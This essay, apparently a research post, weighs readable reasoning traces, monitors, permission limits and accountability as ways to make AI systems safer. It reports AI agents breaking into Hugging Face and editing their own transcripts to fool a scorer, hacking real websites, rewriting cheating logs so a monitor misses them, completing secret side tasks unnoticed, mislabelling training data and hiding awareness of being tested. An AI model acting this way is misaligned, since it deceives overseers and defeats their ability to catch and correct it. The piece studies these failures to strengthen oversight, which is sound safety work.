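Reading 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or about 7,500 words, takes half an hour at 250 words a minute. If a system produces that much for each of 1,000 tasks a day, reading it all would take 500 hours, or 63 people working eight-hour days. Henry notes that METR and Redwood Research had only six days on site to study the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in.

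Schulz expects that people will mostly not do the monitoring once a system is in wide use. Another language model then reads the traces, so its opaque part must be trusted too. Using a model as the monitor can still be worthwhile, because it has a narrower job and testers can measure how often it fails.

Anthropic tested one of its training monitors by having Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of cheating to make them harder to detect. After a single rewrite, the monitor still flagged every kind of cheating often enough to count as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the cheats fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor. But a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's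 reinforcement learning episodes, and Anthropic does not know whether this significantly affected how the model reasons.

The record may also be false. According to Henry, METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. They had successfully altered about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The alterations were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Developers could prevent much of this by writing the log to a computer that the agents cannot reach.

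### Stopping the harm in time

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The system was not running at the time. Anthropic had a similar failure. thezvi points out that models in one of Anthropic's tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

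thezvi summarises part of Anthropic's case for safety as the claim that a model would have to think about a harmful act so much that it would get caught at least once before succeeding. Whether this helps depends on what people do after catching it. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, up from about zero for earlier models. Suppose a monitor catches every unsuccessful attempt. If the company shuts the system down at the first alarm, the chance that the model ever succeeds is 3.8%. If nobody reads the alarms and the model makes 50 attempts, the chance is

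1 − 0.962^50 ≈ 86%.

Companies can correct this kind of failure much more easily than they can explain a neural network, so it is not a strong objection to traces. But it shows that a readable record needs a running monitor and someone who responds. The system also has to wait for the check before taking any irreversible action.

A smaller opaque part therefore makes a system safer against harms that need long reasoning, because it leaves fewer dangerous tasks that the model can work out unseen. This requires the developer to have measured what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, protected the log and arranged to respond quickly. A smaller opaque part does little to prevent quick, careless or biased decisions.

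### Predicting what a system can do

Another argument for known parts is that they let people predict a system's behaviour in situations they have not tested. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that even with all of ChatGPT's numbers, he could not say what it would do until he tried it.

Someone who understands every part of a program can know the limits on what it will do, even without being able to predict its choices within those limits. For example, a programmer may understand every line of a chess program and still be unable to say which move it will choose without running it. But the programmer can be sure that it will never move a rook diagonally, because the code that generates moves doesn't allow it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point, citing a study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording which argues that complete access to a microprocessor's parts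 does not guarantee an understanding of how it works.

Limiting the actions a system can take has an advantage over listing dangers, because a list of available actions can be known to be complete. Anthropic's August assessment considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, but thezvi objects that ruling out eight pathways does not rule out the ones nobody thought of. A payment program whose code allows only "pay", "refuse" and "refer" can take no other action, though those actions may still have unexpected consequences.

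Limiting a system's abilities is much harder than limiting its permissions. Leahy says that even his bounded system would stop being bounded if someone ran it in a loop. Developers can no longer assume that the leading models are too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview may be capable of every task its risk pathways require, if it has enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. Anthropic's assessment depends instead on the model being less capable when it has to work covertly.

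The predictability argument therefore gives good reason to put known code between a model and the outside world. It gives less reason to expect that making the model smaller or more readable will limit what the whole system can achieve.

### Making people answerable

Readable reasoning could also make it easier to hold people responsible for what their systems do. *Suspicious Minds*, by Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (Lawfare, 2026), argues that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. It begins with the incidents of 2026, which included an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems and a false tip that Anthropic agents sent to a real police department.

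After an incident like these, a court or regulator will probably want to know whether the company could have prevented it. A readable plan written a day in advance is strong evidence that it could have. Because the agents had written down their reasoning, OpenAI could say how much warning its monitor would have given. If they had planned silently, OpenAI could more easily have said that nobody could have known.

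The problem is harder in government. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes how secrecy already makes it difficult to confirm that American national security officials act legally and can justify their decisions, and says that AI is making this worse. A Lawfare review of Ashley Deeks's book on the subject adds that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train these systems, especially when private contractors train them. A trace of one decision would not contain that information, so accountability also requires records of how the system was developed.

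One objection is that the law can hold a company responsible without knowing its system's reasons, by making it pay for all the damage the system causes. This would compensate victims and give the company a motive to be careful. But someone in Lipps's position still wouldn't know what evidence to challenge, and liability works badly when nobody can tell that a decision was wrong.

Accountability can also conflict with monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* considers whether developers should show the chain of thought to users so that users can report problems. To avoid legal trouble or embarrassment, developers might then feel pressure to train the model to write text that looks safe, which would make the text less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The paper makes no recommendation. A possible compromise is to show the original text only to auditors and courts and give users a separate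 explanation, though users would then have to trust the people who see the original.

### What guarantees add up to

Suppose a readable program makes n calls to an opaque model, and each call fails with probability at most e. The chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

P(any failure) ≤ n × e.

If each of 200 calls has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 200 × 0.001 = 20%. For 1,000 calls the limit is 100%, which is no guarantee. These limits hold whether or not failures are independent. If they are independent, the chances are about 18% and 63%, so the limit isn't misleadingly pessimistic.

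Dividing a task into smaller opaque pieces may make each piece easier to study, but it can weaken the guarantee for the whole task because there are many more chances for something to go wrong. If a developer replaces one large call that fails 1% of the time with 200 small ones that each fail 0.1% of the time, the upper bound on the chance of failure rises from 1% to 20%.

Checks between the calls can more than make up for this. If ordinary code catches 99% of the failures, the chance that a call fails and the code misses it is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one missed failure is then at most 0.2% over 200 calls and 1% over 1,000. Without such checks, the model would need a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to match this, and testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident of that rate.

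The failure rate also has to hold on the inputs the system meets in use. Suppose testers measure 0.1%, but 1% of real invoices are of a kind they never tried, on which the model fails half the time. The true rate is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.6%,

and 200 × 0.6% is 120%, so the guarantee has disappeared. An attacker can do worse by finding one input on which the model always fails and submitting it repeatedly.

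In a chain of calls, most inputs come from earlier calls, so testing each call on neat, hand-written examples is not enough. But developers do not have to test every strange input that an earlier failure might produce. The chance of any failure is the sum, over all calls, of the chance that the first failure happens at that call, so each call's failure rate only has to hold on inputs that arise when every earlier call has succeeded.

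Some proposed rules for combining assurances are more generous. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Xiaofei Zhao suggests 0.6 as a conservative score for a pair of models that vote on an answer and have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. If these were success rates for two calls that both had to succeed, the pair would succeed at most 60% of the time. It could succeed as little as 40% of the time, if the first call's failures (20%) never overlapped with the second's (40%).

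Overlap has the opposite effect when calls check each other. Two monitors that are copies of the same model may miss the same attacks. A company therefore can't multiply its safeguards' failure rates to estimate how often they all fail at once, unless it has evidence that the safeguards fail for different reasons.

### What the opaque part can affect

A narrow output limits what one call can do. If a model can answer only yes or no, it can choose between two courses of action, whatever it has computed internally. But if a program makes 100 such calls and each answer leads to a different branch, the answers can select among

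2^100 ≈ 10^30

courses. That is about as much choice as writing six tokens freely, since each token can carry about 17 bits. A model confined to yes-or-no answers could therefore carry out a long plan if the surrounding program gave it enough branches.

The number of courses of action open to a model does not determine how dangerous they are. If a model gives 100 yes-or-no answers, each approving or refusing a payment of at most 1,000, it can choose any combination of payments but can never spend more than 100,000. A single yes-or-no answer that releases a company's entire bank balance could do far more damage.

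We can include this by multiplying each call's failure rate by the most that a failure could cost:

expected loss ≤ e₁L₁ + e₂L₂ + … + eₙLₙ.

If a system makes 200 opaque payment calls, each with a failure rate of 0.1% and a maximum loss of 1,000, its expected loss is at most 200. If another system makes one opaque call with the same failure rate and control over 10 million, its expected loss is at most 10,000. The second system has one opaque decision instead of 200, but its maximum expected loss is 50 times as high.

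Some small outputs have effects that are hard to limit. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. A label may be a single bit, but a company might use thousands of them to decide what a later model learns. The harm would then depend on how that model is used, and nobody could reliably estimate it when the labels are written.

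Shrinking the opaque part is therefore only one of two ways to make a system safer. The other is to limit what that part can affect, through spending limits, restricted permissions and delays before irreversible actions. This often takes less work, and it also works for decisions that don't need long reasoning. But it doesn't help someone who wants an AI system to do research or run a business, because such a system is valuable because of the wide range of things it can do.

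### The case against requiring an open box

Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about a model's internal workings is useful. They call it the open-box fallacy to claim that such evidence should decide whether anyone may deploy a system, and they argue that inner transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for that decision.

Some critics argue that a full explanation of an AI system is unnecessary when people can check its outputs independently. They compare AI to surgery. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain works, relying on exams, supervised practice, records of her results, liability for mistakes and a procedure for withdrawing her licence. A rule that required a full explanation of every AI system would therefore hold AI to a different kind of standard from the one societies apply to human experts.

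Transparency is not enough, because a fully understood system can still be wrong for a particular job or have nobody responsible for it. A model's abilities are also uneven. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on one complex task beyond the AI's ability. They conclude that a model should be permitted only for particular uses, never in general.

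They propose six requirements, which would look like this for the invoice company:

| Requirement | Question for the company |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Is the model handling only the kinds of invoice it has permission to handle? |
| Verifier strength | Can somebody check its decisions independently? |
| Monitoring | Would the company notice if it got worse? |
| Accountability | Which named person or firm is responsible? |
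| Contestability | Can a rejected supplier get reasons and appeal? |
| Revocation | What would make the company switch it off, and who decides? |

Each requirement scores 0 or 1, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. An excellent explanation of the model therefore can't compensate for having no appeals process.

This is a convincing account of what the invoice company needs. A supplier who loses business because of the model's favouritism would probably benefit more from an appeal than from an attribution graph. The earlier *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) went further, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while black-box interaction with the model is both. This claim goes too far for a model with a rare trigger, such as the one that behaves well until 2032.

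The surgeon comparison, like the accountant comparison, ignores how far one model's hidden fault can spread. Judging surgeons by exams and past results also assumes that they behave similarly when nobody is testing them. Konrad and colleagues cite evidence that models can often recognise a test. Shown one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is often aware of being evaluated and does not always say so. Konrad and colleagues respond by proposing a wider range of evaluators, but if all of them judge only behaviour, the same deception could fool them all.

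Their survey of existing practice gives their argument too little support. They rate how well the rules for medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice meet the six requirements, and each field gets a low rating on at least one. In medicine, for example, only 62 of 692 approved AI devices had documents that included a prospective study of the device's performance after release. If a low rating counted as a zero, permission would be withheld in all five fields under their own standard. Societies have built institutions that let them use experts they can't see inside, but they have not yet built the same institutions around AI.

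Konrad and colleagues also consider the objection that only interpretability can detect a model with deceptive aims. They agree that examining the model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to find such aims, but reply that understanding a model does not give control over it. They cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well hazard information could be detected inside a model and how the model behaved.

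That gap is a good reason not to expect a model to act on everything it represents, but a weaker reason not to use interpretability as an alarm. If a probe detects a hazard that the model's answer doesn't account for, the surrounding program can withhold the answer and call a doctor without correcting anything inside the model. The larger the gap, the more such an alarm could add to a check on the output alone.

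*The Open-Box Fallacy* therefore shows that not every deployed system has to be transparent, but it does not show that shrinking the opaque part is useless. The paper itself requires independent checks and appeals, and readable steps can make the checks stronger and the appeals more informative. Its argument is strongest for narrow uses where outputs can be checked and mistakes reversed, and weakest for powerful agents inside AI companies, whose work is hard to check and whose possible aims are the main worry.

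### The cost of restraint

A developer who limits the opaque part may end up with a slower, weaker or more expensive product. Weight-sparse transformers are the extreme case, but a developer who keeps a standard design still gives up any gain from letting the model reason at length in its activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests that developers might sometimes use an earlier version of a model if later training makes its reasoning harder to monitor. It also warns against committing to preserve written reasoning in its present form no matter what, because that could rule out training methods that make models safer in other ways.

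Whether a company will pay for a readable system depends partly on who is harmed by errors. Suppose an opaque system costs 0.01 per invoice and a readable one costs 0.10. For 100,000 invoices, the readable system costs an extra 9,000. If it prevents an overcharge of 500 on one invoice in a thousand, it saves 50,000, so the company will choose it even if no law requires it. But if the main victims are honest suppliers who lose business, the company bears the cost and gets little of the benefit, and competition discourages restraint most strongly in such cases.

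Losing customers to a less careful rival reduces the benefit of making a system safer but can't by itself reverse it, though developers often cite this loss as a reason that restraint is pointless. Suppose two developers share a market equally, and one halves the risk from its system by making it more readable. Total risk falls by 25%. If 40% of that developer's customers then leave for the rival, its market share drops to 30%, but total risk is still 15% lower than it was originally. The result could be worse than doing nothing if the rival used the extra money to build something more dangerous sooner, which is a serious possibility when both are racing to develop more capable AI.

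Anthropic's recent decisions show how limited voluntary restraint can be. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" and did not plan to release a more powerful internal model. It was not slowing development broadly. thezvi notes that Anthropic would keep using the model internally, and might have held it back because it was specialised or dangerous, or because releasing it would help competitors. Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse, but doesn't reduce the risk that the model will sabotage the research it is helping with.

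Schulz observes that the most advanced systems in use need not have the most capable design possible, because developers may avoid designs that are hard to make safe, voluntarily or under pressure from governments. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of choosing a less capable design. Regulators would still have to decide what to limit, and a cap on the size of the opaque part would still allow a small opaque model to be put in control of a power station.
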